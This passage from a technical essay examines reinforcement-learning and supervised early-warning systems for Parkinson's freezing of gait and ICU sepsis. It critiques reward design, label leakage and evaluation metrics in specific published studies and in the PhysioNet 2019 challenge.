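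Other results are weaker. In *Good vibrations*, 31 patients tried vibrating socks and sounds, and no type of cue reduced the group's frozen time. Twenty-two patients did respond, meaning their frozen time fell by more than a tenth, but with three types of cue to try, some would pass that mark by chance. In *On-Demand Cueing Sensitive to Step Variability*, patients froze least often with on-demand cues, which were active for only 10% to 13% of their walking time. The difference from continuous cueing was not statistically significant, but even if the two methods worked equally well, on-demand cueing would spare patients most of the cues.

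A false alarm from a gait device gives the wearer an unnecessary burst of sound or vibration, and perhaps makes the next cue slightly less effective. This does less harm than a false alarm that calls a nurse to a bed, but the harm adds up. In *Performance of a Personalized Smart Cueing Device to Detect Freezing of Gait*, van der Laan, van Wegen and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial device, the Cue2walk, in the homes of 24 patients. Some of the researchers work for its manufacturer. With its standard settings, the device detected 28% of freezes. After an operator tuned it to each patient, it detected 89%, with a specificity of 93.3%. The researchers calculated specificity over 1.5-second stretches, or 40 per minute, so the tuned device gave roughly 2.7 false detections per minute of normal walking.

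The Cue2walk detects a freeze on average 1.6 seconds after it has begun. To cue the patient earlier, a device has to predict the freeze, and a prediction half a second ahead would be of little use. The device needs time to process its readings and produce the cue, and the patient needs time to notice it and adjust their walking. Users of the Cue2walk take 80 to 90 steps a minute, so a two-second warning gives them about three steps and a six-second warning eight or nine. If the cue comes a minute ahead, the patient may well have stopped paying attention to it by the time the freeze begins.

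### An agent that waits or places a flag

Sukmana and colleagues trained their agent on *Daphnet Freezing of Gait* (Roggen, Plotnik and Hausdorff, 2010), an old and widely available set of recordings. In 2008, patients at a Tel Aviv hospital wore accelerometers on the ankle, thigh and trunk while they walked in a straight line, made turns and fetched coffee from another room. The researchers wanted to record as many freezes as possible. Ten patients took part, and Sukmana and colleagues used data from the eight who froze.

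The agent does not receive the raw acceleration. A method called dynamic mode decomposition first splits the signal into patterns of movement, or modes $\phi_k$, with amplitudes $\alpha_k$. Sukmana and colleagues multiply the largest amplitude by the average size of the modes to get one number, the Triple Index:

$$TI=\max_k|\alpha_k|\times\operatorname{mean}_k\lVert\phi_k\rVert$$

This number tends to drop in the seconds before a freeze, as the patient's steps lose their regular rhythm. Sukmana and colleagues build the agent's state from six values extracted from a ten-second window. Five describe the index: its mean, standard deviation and slope, and two measures of how far its highest value lies above the mean. The sixth is the time remaining until the freeze.

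Each training episode covers the 15 seconds before one freeze. At every step the agent either waits or places a flag, which stands for a warning to the patient. It learns the value of the two actions with a double deep Q-network. An ordinary deep Q-network moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and picking the best of several noisy estimates makes that target too high. Suppose waiting and flagging are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. The larger of the two estimates will average 0.5. The double version chooses the next action with one network and takes its value from a second, older copy:

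$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{target}}\Big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

This reduces the bias, which could otherwise inflate the value of waiting and delay the flag. The agent also uses prioritised experience replay, storing past steps and learning again most often from those where its estimate was furthest from the target, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

### The reward and its missing boundary

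Sukmana and colleagues first tried a simpler reward, but the agent often failed to place any flag. They then changed two of the reward's terms.

| Event | Simpler reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate flag | +100 | +150 |
| Early flag (more than 15 s ahead) | −40 | −40 |
| Late flag (less than 6 s ahead) | −60 | −60 |
| Failure | −200 | −200 |
| Each wait | 0 | +0.1 |

The results do not fit these limits. When Sukmana and colleagues trained and tested the agent on recordings of the same patient, Subject 1 had four test freezes. The average lead time was 5.05 seconds, the longest 6.87 and the shortest 4.30. The other two lead times must then add up to 9.03 seconds, and since neither is below 4.30, neither can be above 4.73. Three of the four flags therefore came less than 6 seconds ahead and should each have lost 60 points. The average reward should have been

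$$\frac{150-3\times60}{4}=-7.5$$

plus a little for waiting. Sukmana and colleagues report 120.82.

Another patient's result helps to locate the real limit. In the experiment with the simpler reward, the agent placed a single flag for Subject 8, 4.62 seconds before the freeze, and it scored 151.50. That looks like 150 for an accurate flag and 1.50 for 15 waits, so the program must have accepted 4.62 seconds as accurate. (It also looks like the final reward, not the simpler one, which pays at most 100. Sukmana and colleagues seem to have scored both agents on the same scale.)

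The upper limit is doubtful too. If every flag between 15 and 6 seconds ahead earned 150 points, the best policy would be to flag at the first step of the episode and give every patient 15 seconds of warning, but the trained agent's longest lead time was 8.72 seconds. Sukmana and colleagues call 6 seconds the optimal target, so the program may have rewarded a range on either side of that. The published limits do not specify the reward well enough to reproduce the agent.

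### What the waiting bonus is worth

The final reward is supposed to promote caution, and the obvious candidate is the 0.1 points for each wait. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, even an endless series of waits would be worth only

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10$$

points, and no episode is endless. Subject 8's 15 waits between 15 and 4.62 seconds ahead suggest that a step lasts about 0.7 seconds. An entire episode then has some 22 steps, and its waiting bonuses add up to about 2 points, against 150 for an accurate flag.

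Suppose the agent has reached the accurate zone, wherever that begins. It can flag now for 150 points, or wait one step and flag then:

$$0.1+0.99\times150=148.6$$

By waiting, the agent loses 1.5 points to the discount and gains 0.1 from the bonus, a net loss of 1.4. The bonus would have to be 15 times as large before the agent had any reason to wait. A bonus of that size could change the best policy, because it is not a potential of the kind that Ng and colleagues proved harmless. At 0.1, it doesn't change what the agent should do inside the zone.

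The agent should indeed wait before the zone opens, but because of the 150 points for flagging in the zone rather than the bonuses. Ten steps before the zone, waiting and then flagging has a present value of 136.6 points, of which the bonuses contribute less than 1, so an agent without the bonus would wait just as long.

The penalties do not discourage flagging either. An early flag loses 40 points only if it comes more than 15 seconds ahead, and every episode starts at 15 seconds, so this penalty never applies. If "failure" means never placing a flag, staying silent is the worst choice, because it loses 200 points while a late flag loses only 60. Under both rewards, the best policy is to always flag as soon as the accurate zone opens.

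The position of the zone is the remaining reason for the agent to wait. If the program rewards flags around 6 seconds ahead and gives less for earlier ones, the agent can earn more by letting the first part of each episode pass. This is better described as a preference for a particular lead time than as caution, because a freeze comes in every episode and the agent isn't waiting for more certainty that one will.

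### Two agents and their silences

Sukmana and colleagues trained the final agent on seven patients and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each patient. They also trained it on 80% of one patient's data and tested it on the rest. The average lead time was 5.16 seconds for new patients and 3.98 seconds for patients whose data the agent had trained on. These averages exclude flags placed after the freeze had begun.

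Surprisingly, the agent did worse with familiar patients, but an error in the averages may explain much of the gap. Subject 6's two test freezes had lead times of 5.74 and 3.09 seconds, which average 4.42 seconds, but the reported average is 2.21, exactly half. For Subjects 8 and 9, the reported average is also shorter than the shortest lead time, which is impossible if both figures come from the same flags. Doubling all three averages would raise the overall figure from 3.98 to about 5 seconds.

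The counts show the effect of the new reward most clearly. The table totals the results for the eight patients, and the final agent's results come from the tests on new patients. Sukmana and colleagues do not state which test they used for the simpler reward, but the number of freezes suggests it was the same one.

| | Simpler reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes tested | 210 | 196 |
| No flag at all | 136 | 5 |
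| Flags placed | 74 | 191 |
| Flags inside the freeze | 14 (19% of flags) | 34 (18% of flags) |
| Flags before the freeze | 60 (29% of freezes) | 157 (80% of freezes) |
| Mean lead time | 5.39 s | 5.16 s |
| Longest lead time | 14.35 s | 8.72 s |

The second agent warned far more often, so it placed more than twice as many flags inside a freeze, where they come too late. The share of flags that came too late hardly changed, and neither did the mean lead time.

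Sukmana and colleagues conclude that the simpler reward left the agent less motivated to predict. The scoring doesn't support this, because staying silent loses 200 points under both rewards, and rewarding an agent for waiting gives it, if anything, a reason to flag less. The first agent had probably not learned its reward very well. If so, more training would have made it less cautious, and it would have flagged.

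It is hard to tell why the second agent learned better, because the larger prize and the waiting bonus were introduced together. A prize of 150 widens the gap between a good flag and a bad one, which may make the good flag easier to learn. Chance may also have played a part, since deep Q-networks can give quite different results when retrained from another random starting point, and Sukmana and colleagues report no repeated runs. Two more agents, one with +150 and no bonus and one with +100 and the bonus, would have helped to separate these explanations, preferably with several runs each.

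Over 9,000 training episodes, the agent practised on some freezes up to 3,500 times and never saw others. Sukmana and colleagues write that each episode started from a randomly chosen freeze, but an even random choice among some 300 freezes would have given each about 30 episodes. They blame the imbalance for the freezes the agent missed, which they put at 31 of 307 (10%) for new patients and 24 of 307 (8%) for familiar ones.

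Those misses are hard to reconcile with the detailed results, which cover 196 freezes in new patients, 5 of them unflagged, and 45 in familiar patients, all flagged. If the second test held back only a fifth of each patient's data, the agent faced far fewer than 307 freezes, and 24 misses would be a much larger share of them. The total of 307 is also uncertain, since *Daphnet Freezing of Gait* lists 237 instances.

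Subject 5, who froze often, accounted for 18 of the agent's 34 late flags, meaning those raised during a freeze. Across the eight patients, those who froze more densely also had a larger share of late flags (the correlation was 0.76 in the tests on familiar patients and a less certain 0.63 in the tests on new ones). Patients who freeze more densely would also have the most use for a warning. When freezes follow each other closely, the 15 seconds before one may include the end of another, which leaves the agent little normal walking to compare the signal with.

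### The longest warning as a measure of success

Fu and colleagues, who introduced the Triple Index, reached a mean lead time of 6.13 seconds with a supervised method. Sukmana and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not beat this average. They base their claim instead on its longest lead times, which were 8.72 seconds for a new patient and 7.89 for a familiar one. From these maximums, they conclude that the agent can use favourable signals to warn earlier.

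The maximum warning time is a poor measure of a warning system because it describes one freeze out of 196 and grows with the number of freezes in the test. It can also be high when the timing is erratic. A program that gave warnings at random moments would reach nearly 15 seconds. The agent with the simpler reward reached 14.35 seconds but gave no warning before two-thirds of freezes. A third agent, from which Sukmana and colleagues removed the six inputs, reached 14.96 seconds but missed 85 of 209 freezes.

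The comparison with a supervised baseline has a different flaw. Sukmana and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the last 6 seconds before a freeze, but counted its first alert only within the last 4 seconds. Its lead time therefore could not exceed 4 seconds, while the agent could raise an alert from 15 seconds before the freeze. They also set the network's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%, and the agent had no such limit. With the six inputs, the network's lead time averaged 0.97 seconds for new patients and 2.77 seconds for familiar ones. The network may well be the weaker predictor, but the 4-second cap prevents this comparison from showing by how much.

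### A countdown to the freeze

The most serious problem is the sixth input. Sukmana and colleagues describe it as the remaining time, and elsewhere as the time to the freeze. In a recording, a program can calculate this value because someone has already marked when the freeze began. A device on a patient's leg can't calculate it, since the time to the next freeze is exactly what the device is supposed to predict. Giving it to the agent is label leakage. (Some sepsis studies contain a related error in how they align their data in time, which a later section covers.)

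The agent's state includes a countdown to the freeze, so it can give warnings without any information about walking. The rule "flag when the countdown reads 6 seconds" would warn of every freeze in the test exactly 6 seconds ahead, for both new and familiar patients, even if the other five inputs were noise. The agent's average warning time of 5.16 seconds is slightly worse than that.

It is less certain how much the agent relied on the countdown. Its lead times for a single patient typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 seconds, so it had not learned the simple rule cleanly. Sukmana and colleagues report that the neural network in the baseline received the same six inputs. With a countdown among them, it should have reached its 4-second ceiling easily, but it fell far short. Either both programs trained badly, or the remaining time is less informative than its description suggests.

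When Sukmana and colleagues removed all six inputs together, the agent's flags came 7.8 seconds ahead on average. Their timing also varied much more, with a typical standard deviation of 2.8 seconds, up from 1.7. Losing either the countdown or the information about the patient's gait could explain this result. Removing only the countdown would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Even that would not remove the leak completely. Every episode begins 15 seconds before a freeze, so an agent that keeps track of elapsed time can work out when the freeze will come. The present network has no memory beyond its ten-second window, but Sukmana and colleagues plan to add a type of network with longer memory. They would have to start episodes at random times, and end many of them without a freeze, before a good score could count as evidence that the agent predicts freezing.

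### No false alarms to learn from

Sukmana and colleagues set out to balance premature warnings, which they call false alarms, against late ones. They also caution that flags raised during a freeze, which are late alerts, could cause false alarms. Every episode in their experiment ends in a freeze, so a false alarm in the strict sense, a warning about a patient who would have kept walking, cannot occur.

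The reward has no term for a false alarm, and adding one would not have changed the trained agent. The probability of a freeze is always 1 here, which is above the single-decision threshold, $F/(F+B+M)$, for any finite false-alarm penalty $F$.

It is possible to estimate how the agent might behave if they added normal walking to the training and kept their other numbers. Suppose a false cue costs 40 points, the same as an early flag. A hit earns 150 and a miss loses 200, so the threshold for a single decision would be

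$$\frac{40}{40+150+200}\approx10\%$$

The agent would cue a patient who had a one-in-ten chance of freezing, and would accept almost nine false cues for each freeze it caught. That many false cues may be acceptable when the cue is a brief vibration, or they may make patients stop noticing it. Nobody can tell which from these recordings, so the designers would have to ask patients or run a trial to decide how many false cues to accept.

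Even then, the laboratory recordings would make the agent look better than it would be at home. *Wearable assistant for Parkinson's disease patients with the freezing of gait symptom* (2010), which describes the original experiment, reports a little over eight hours of recordings. They contain 237 freezes, or about one every two minutes. Most patients freeze less often at home, so the same agent would give more false cues there for every true one.

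Sukmana and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms by smoothing the signal and confirming each prediction in a second step. Both would probably help, but the added delay would shorten the patient's warning. They also plan to vary the reward values to see how the lead time changes. The training data would first need to include walks without freezing for that experiment to show anything about caution.

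### Accuracy at each distance from the freeze

A better evaluation would report how reliable the warnings are at each lead time. *Freezing Prediction Horizon* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a supervised predictor tested on 55 patients from two clinics in Singapore and on two public datasets. It plots the predictor's macro-F1 across a range of lead times instead of using one fixed window before the freeze. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class such as "about to freeze" counts as much as ordinary walking. In the Singapore data, the score was stable at lead times up to about 2.5 seconds and gradually declined at longer ones.

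Those patients and sensors differ from the ones in the Tel Aviv recordings, so the curve does not prove that a reliable warning at 5 or 8 seconds is impossible. It does make the agent's lead times look ambitious, since data from seven times as many patients gave stable predictions only half as far ahead. A designer can also use the curve to choose a lead time. If patients need two seconds to respond to a cue, there is little reason to give up accuracy for a six-second warning. If they need five, the designer can see how much accuracy would be lost.

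Other studies of freezing report more than a lead time, but not a curve. *Prediction of Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease Using a Random Forest* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a hit rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of 27% for a supervised predictor. The false-positive rate is discouraging, but it gives some idea of what wearing the device would be like. In *Personalized prediction system for early prediction of freezing of gait in Parkinson's*, Elbatanouny, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor fitted to each of six patients. A Royal Society press release about that work, *AI could warn of freezing when walking, a common symptom of Parkinson's*, gives the predictor's accuracy as nearly 99%.

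Scoring by accuracy alone can reward a detector that rarely or never raises an alarm, as it did for the ward monitor. The patients in *Good vibrations* were frozen for 11% of their walking time when on medication and without cues, so a detector that never reported a freeze would have been 89% accurate. Scoring by lead time alone can reward excessive cueing, because a device that cues constantly is never late. A fair test of Sukmana and colleagues' agent would measure the share of freezes it flags at least one, two, four and six seconds ahead, and the number of false cues it gives per hour of ordinary walking. The recordings contain enough normal walking to attempt both measurements, provided the agent makes its choices without the countdown.

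## Warning of sepsis in intensive care

Most patients in intensive care never develop sepsis there, so a program that warns of it can raise false alarms in the strict sense, which was not possible with the recordings of freezing gait. The organisers of a 2019 competition set explicit penalties for false, late, premature and missing alarms. They published the values, so anyone can work out how readily a monitor would have to alert to score well.

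### Why hours matter

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and can make organs fail. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly 1.7 million cases and 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. Over a third of the people who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University explains in a World Economic Forum article (2022) that doctors can easily miss the start because early signs such as fever and confusion are common in other illnesses.

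Reyna and colleagues cite a study of septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in which mortality rose by 3.6% to 9.9% with each hour of delay in treatment. This is an association, and patients who get antibiotics late may differ from those who get them early, for instance because their symptoms are vaguer. An alert that comes an hour sooner may therefore save fewer lives than the figure suggests. A false alert takes up the staff's attention and can also lead to needless antibiotics.

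The onset of sepsis is harder to pinpoint than the start of a freeze. The competition used the Sepsis-3 criteria and defined onset as the earlier of two times. The first is when clinicians suspected an infection, meaning the earlier of the first blood culture and the first intravenous antibiotic, provided the antibiotics continued for at least 72 hours. The second is when a standard organ failure score rose by two points within a day. The rise had to come no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it.

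The onset time therefore depends partly on what the doctors did. Suppose a doctor takes blood cultures at 08:00 and the patient's organs begin to fail at 15:00. The onset is 08:00, and an alert at 09:00 still earns points in the competition even though, unlike an alert at 02:00, it gives the doctor no new information.

### The 2019 score, hour by hour

For the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, entrants had to write a program that predicts sepsis, yes or no, for every hour of a patient's stay, using only current and past data. Under the rules in PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019), each hourly prediction earns or loses points.

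Chang, Rubin and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Imputation and Classification Neural Architecture for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, write the score as formulas. Let $h$ be the number of hours from onset, negative before it and positive after it. For a patient who develops sepsis, an alert earns

$$U_{\text{alert}}(h)=\begin{cases}-0.05 & h<-12\\ (h+12)/6 & -12\le h\le -6\\ (3-h)/9 & -6<h\le 3\end{cases}$$

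and silence earns

$$U_{\text{silence}}(h)=\begin{cases}0 & h<-6\\ -2(h+6)/9 & -6\le h\le 3\end{cases}$$

From three hours after sepsis onset, neither alerts nor missed alerts affect the score. For a patient who never develops sepsis, each hour with an alert incurs a penalty of 0.05, and hours without one incur none. An alert given too early to a patient who later develops sepsis incurs the same penalty as a false alarm.

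The decision depends on the difference in reward between alerting and staying silent. This difference is $B+M$ in the threshold formula $F/(F+B+M)$, where $F$ is 0.05.

| Hours from onset | Alert | Silence | Gap | Alert if the risk is above | False alarms accepted per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 23% | 3 |
| −9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 9.1% | 10 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.8% | 20 |
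| −3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 3.6% | 27 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 2.9% | 33 |
| +3 | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.4% | 40 |

An alert twelve hours before sepsis onset gains nothing under the score. Six hours before onset, alerting is worthwhile with up to twenty false alarms for each true alert. Three hours after onset, the limit rises to forty, although a true alert then earns no reward and only avoids the penalty for not alerting. These limits apply to the least certain alert still worth giving. A decent program will average fewer false alarms per true alert, because many of its alerts are for patients whose risk is well above the threshold.

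The table assumes that the program knows which hour it is in, and no program does. If $q_h$ is the probability that the patient is $h$ hours from onset and $g_h$ is the gap at that hour, alerting is worthwhile when

$$\sum_h q_h\,g_h > 0.05\Big(1-\sum_h q_h\Big)$$

with both sums running from 11 hours before onset to 3 hours after. Suppose the program can tell only that a patient, if septic at all, is equally likely to be at any of those fifteen hours. The average gap is 1.17, so it should alert at a risk above 4.1%, or up to 23 false alarms per true one.

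A program that follows this score tolerates many false alarms to avoid missing sepsis. Reyna and colleagues write that they chose the values to reflect broad clinical realities and that a hospital can substitute its own. A hospital that accepts at most ten false alarms per true alert at onset needs a false-alarm penalty of 0.167 instead of 0.05. This raises the alert threshold six hours before onset from 4.8% to 14%.

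### What the score pays for over a whole stay

The score treats every hour separately, so its effect is clearest when the hours are added up. The totals below are for one patient who develops sepsis and whose record covers all the relevant hours. In all but the last two rows, the monitor keeps alerting every hour until three hours after onset.

| What the monitor does | Total points |
|---|---|
| Alerts from 27 hours before onset | 6.75 |
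| Alerts from 11 hours before onset | 7.50 |
| Alerts from 6 hours before onset | 5.00 |
| Alerts from onset | −2.67 |
| Alerts once, 6 hours before onset, then stays silent | −9.00 |
| Never alerts | −10.00 |

A single alert at the ideal hour is worth almost nothing, because the monitor earns one point for it and then loses ten over the next nine hours for not repeating it, even if a doctor came at once and started antibiotics. The invented monitor in the background section also had a reason to repeat its alerts, since every hit was rewarded. Here the penalty for silence adds to that incentive.

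The score also gives only a small penalty for alerts that come a day too soon. Starting alerts 27 hours before onset instead of 11 lowers the score by 0.75 points out of 7.5. A nurse who checks the patient on the first evening and finds nothing wrong might consider the early alert a more serious problem than this penalty implies.

For each septic patient, a perfect monitor scores 17.5 points more than a silent one, which is as much as 350 hours of false alarms would lose. In the 2019 manuscript of their paper, Reyna and colleagues count 1,790 septic patients among 20,336 at the first hospital system, or about ten patients without sepsis for each one with it. Records there average 36 hours per patient. If stays without sepsis were about that long, a monitor that alerted every hour for everybody would lose about 19 points in false alarms per septic patient and gain at most 17.5, so it would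 score slightly worse than a silent one. At the second hospital system, where 5.7% of patients had sepsis instead of 8.8%, the false alarms would lose about 28 points per septic patient, so the same penalties would put constant alerting well behind silence.

### Results at three hospital systems

The 104 teams submitted 853 programs, and the organisers could score programs from 88 teams. They rescaled the totals so that a program that never alerts gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The teams trained their programs on data from 40,336 patients in two hospital systems, A and B. The final test included new patients from both systems and patients from a third, C, whose data no team had seen. Reyna and colleagues list the results in a shorter conference paper with the same title, and Chang and colleagues, at Philips, report their own results.

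| Program | Overall | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| Second place | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Third place | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| Chang and colleagues (ninth) | 0.328 | 0.411 | 0.389 | −0.159 |
| Best unofficial entry | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 |

At hospital C, all of these programs scored lower than a program that never alerts. If C's patients had complete records, the winner scored about two points less per septic patient than it would have by never alerting. It lost that many more points to false alarms than it gained from true alerts, even though the scoring gives each false alarm only a small penalty.

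Part of the reason may be that programs had learned how particular hospitals collect their data. Reyna and colleagues say that programs that had done so tended to do badly at C. For example, Chang and colleagues later built a second model whose inputs included whether staff had measured a given value and how often. Staff order more tests when they are worried, so these inputs reflect their suspicions as well as the patient's condition. The second model improved the team's scores at A and B, but at C it scored −0.156, hardly better than before.

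The correlations suggest a second reason, which may be that the ranking of patients carried over from A to C better than the thresholds did. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with sepsis than to a randomly chosen case without it. It measures how well a model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. Programs with a high AUROC at A also tended to have a high AUROC at C (the rank correlation across programs was 0.94), but their challenge scores at A and C were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A threshold that corresponds to a 4% risk in one hospital may correspond to 1% in another, and then most of the alerts it triggers aren't worth raising.

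The programs also shared errors. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, compared the entries' hourly predictions and found especially high agreement at C, which reflected these errors. They then combined selected programs by vote, and the combination outperformed the individual programs, above all at C. However, they used one voting rule for A and B and another for C, which they already knew was the difficult case. A hospital installing a program for the first time would not know whether its own case was difficult.

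Chang and colleagues had also combined three models, predicting sepsis if any one of them did. This is a sensible way to avoid misses when a false alarm loses only 0.05 points. But it also lets the model most prone to predicting sepsis trigger an alarm alone, which may have lost many points at C.

### Maximising the score by classification

Do designers need reinforcement learning to maximise such a score? Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, prove that they don't. Number all the hours in the data from 1 to $n$, let $\hat y_i$ be the program's choice in hour $i$ (+1 for alert, −1 for silence), and let $g_i$ be the points for alerting minus the points for silence. Then

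$$\arg\max\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(\hat y_i)\;=\;\arg\min\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|\,\big[\hat y_i\ne\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the choice is wrong and 0 when it is right. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted count of classification errors.

In each hour, the worse choice earns $|g_i|$ fewer points than the better one. The program's total score is therefore the best possible total minus the sum of the weights $|g_i|$ of its errors. The best possible total doesn't depend on the program, so the program with the highest score also has the lowest weighted error.

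To use the result, a team relabels its data. An hour at onset gets the label "alert" and a weight of 1.67. An hour from a patient without sepsis gets the label "silence" and a weight of 0.05, and so does an hour that falls 20 hours before onset, although that patient will become septic. The labels in the training files are different because PhysioNet switched them to "sepsis" six hours before onset. A program trained on those labels would learn not to alert 11 to 7 hours before onset, when an alert already earns points.

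A learning algorithm cannot easily minimise a count that jumps between 0 and 1, so Hammoud and colleagues replaced the count with weighted cross-entropy, a smooth penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to minimise this penalty, then tried every possible threshold on the training data and kept the best. The program scored 0.332 and came sixth.

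They then examined how the program would behave at the bedside, where staff would notice the first alert rather than the score summed over hours. On held-out patients from A and B, at the highest-scoring threshold, it flagged 45% of the patients without sepsis at least once during their stay. Given the share of septic patients in the data, even a program that found every case at that false-alarm rate would have been right about at most about 15% of the patients it flagged. Among the septic patients it found, the median first alert came 27 hours before onset, far earlier than the window the organisers wanted.

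Hammoud and colleagues attribute the early alerts to the score. It weights an error at onset 33 times as heavily as one more than twelve hours earlier, so a small improvement at onset can outweigh many premature alerts. That is surely part of the explanation, but the model also seems to have learned which patients would become septic more than when, and changing the penalties would not correct that. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher predicted risk 15 hours before onset than at onset. The median first alert also came more than 25 hours before onset at every threshold they tried.

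*Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* is valuable because it measures this. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), which reports a normalised score of 0.494, also treats the score alone as insufficient and adds the share of hospital encounters with at least one alert, the share with a false alert, and the median lead time of the first correct alert. A ward manager could use any of these to judge whether the system would be tolerable.

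### What remains for reinforcement learning

The proof works because an alert in this score has no consequences. It doesn't change the patient's next readings or the points for later hours. In the Bellman equation, alerting and waiting therefore lead to the same future, and the future cancels:

$$Q^*(s,\text{alert})-Q^*(s,\text{wait})=\mathbb{E}[g\mid s]$$

The best agent alerts whenever the expected gap is positive, as the weighted classifier does, and the discount factor does not affect this rule. With enough data, a reinforcement-learning agent and a classifier would learn the same policy, though the agent would probably take longer.

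The difference in effort is visible in the training objective that Chang and colleagues used. Their network produces a probability $p$ for each hour, and they maximised the sum of

$$p\,U_{\text{alert}}+(1-p)\,U_{\text{silence}}$$

This is the expected reward of an agent that alerts with probability $p$. A typical reinforcement-learning agent would estimate how to improve it by trying actions and observing their rewards. Chang and colleagues could calculate it directly because the records and the scoring rule give the points for both actions in every hour.

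Reinforcement learning is more useful if an alert changes what happens later. If the first alert ends the episode because a doctor comes and decides on treatment, an agent that alerts 13 hours before onset loses 0.05 points as a penalty, plus the full point it could have earned by alerting seven hours later. That makes the loss from a premature alert 21 times as large, with the penalties unchanged. The agent therefore has a reason to wait for the next blood result, and deciding how long to wait is an optimal-stopping problem that hour-by-hour classification does not solve. The designers would have to choose a new false-alarm penalty, though, because the agent could now lose at most 0.05 points on a patient who never develops sepsis. Previously, it would have lost 1.75 points if its alarm rang through an average stay of 35 hours.

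The same is true of an agent that can order tests, or one whose reward function penalizes the fifth alert of the night more than the first. Such agents would need records of how staff respond to alerts, but the challenge data contain only vital signs, laboratory values and basic facts about the patient.

### Agents trained to time the warning

Hong, Shang and colleagues, in *Early Sepsis Prediction with Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, used the competition's data to train an actor-critic agent. One network (the actor) chooses the action, and another (the critic) estimates how good the resulting situation is, so that the actor can learn which choices did better than expected. Both networks were recurrent, meaning they carry information from one hour to the next. The reward was a score function of the kind used in the competition. Hong and colleagues justify their approach by saying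 that earlier methods failed to optimise such a score directly, but Hammoud and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both did so with supervised learning in the same competition.

Hong and colleagues report an average score of −0.15 per patient on their validation data. It is difficult to say whether that is good, because the score could be on either of two scales. On the normalised scale, it would mean the agent did worse than a silent program, one that never raises an alarm. If it is the plain sum of points divided by the number of patients, it looks much better. Under the final rules, a silent program would average about −0.73 points per patient on the training data, because 7% of the patients had sepsis and it would lose up to ten points for each of them. A perfect program would average at most about +0.55. On that scale, −0.15 is about 45% of the way from the silent program's score to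 the perfect one's, close to the winner's results at A and B.

Teams had to submit their abstracts by 15 April 2019, and PhysioNet announced several changes to the competition on 22 April, so the reward may not have had its final values. Without a supervised model scored in the same way on the same patients, the figure is not evidence for or against reinforcement learning.

A later agent, PoEMS (Policy Network-based Early Warning Monitoring System, 2023), reads a patient's record as it grows and issues a warning only when it finds a high risk of sepsis. A parameter lets users choose between earlier warnings and more accurate ones. Users are well placed to make this choice, since an intensive care unit with one nurse per patient can check more doubtful alerts than a crowded one. But a supervised model with an adjustable threshold gives them a similar choice.

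The PoEMS paper reports an AUROC above 91% and earlier, more accurate warnings than competing methods. The AUROC does not measure how early warnings come, and the share of alerts that are false also depends on how common sepsis is. If risk scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis, a model with an AUROC of 91% that catches 80% of septic patients will also flag about 15% of the others. When 7% of patients have sepsis, about 30% of that model's alerts are correct. Comparing lead times is informative only if every method has the same false-alarm rate, because any method can warn earlier by warning more often.

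The choice of test hours can also make a model look better than it is. Some sepsis studies test a model at a fixed time before onset, such as exactly six hours. Clinicians can't know when that hour has come, because it depends on a future onset. The gait recordings had a similar problem, since they always began 15 seconds before a freeze. Testing at a fixed time also ignores how the model behaves at all other hours. Another method takes the highest risk score from the whole period before onset, which gives the model many chances to be right about a patient with a long stay. The 2019 challenge avoided both problems by scoring every hour.

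More recent reinforcement-learning work on sepsis prediction has used agents for other tasks. In one framework for patients recovering from surgery, an actor-critic agent selects the variables a predictor should use but does not decide when to alert. Agents that decide when to give a prediction have mostly come from research on early classification. Renault and colleagues review several of these agents, whose rewards differ in ways that would matter for sepsis. A 2018 agent by Martinez and colleagues is penalized for waiting, and its reward weights right and wrong answers equally. Because sepsis is rare, such a reward would give the agent little reason to alert. EARLIEST, a family of agents that began in 2019, includes only classification errors in the reward and puts the penalty for delay elsewhere in the training objective. EarlyStop-RL (2024) accepts any penalty for each kind of error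 and for each step of delay, so its designers could use a hospital's own penalty for a missed case.

### Alerts in working hospitals

Epic, an electronic health records company, includes a supervised sepsis model in its software. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that an independent evaluation of this widely used model found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases and still gave about seven false alarms for every true one.

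Different penalties would not fix such a model, because they would only move its threshold. Lowering the threshold would improve the 2019 score if the extra alerts had at least a 3% to 5% chance of being right, but a nurse who already answers seven false alarms for each true one may not think those alerts are worthwhile.

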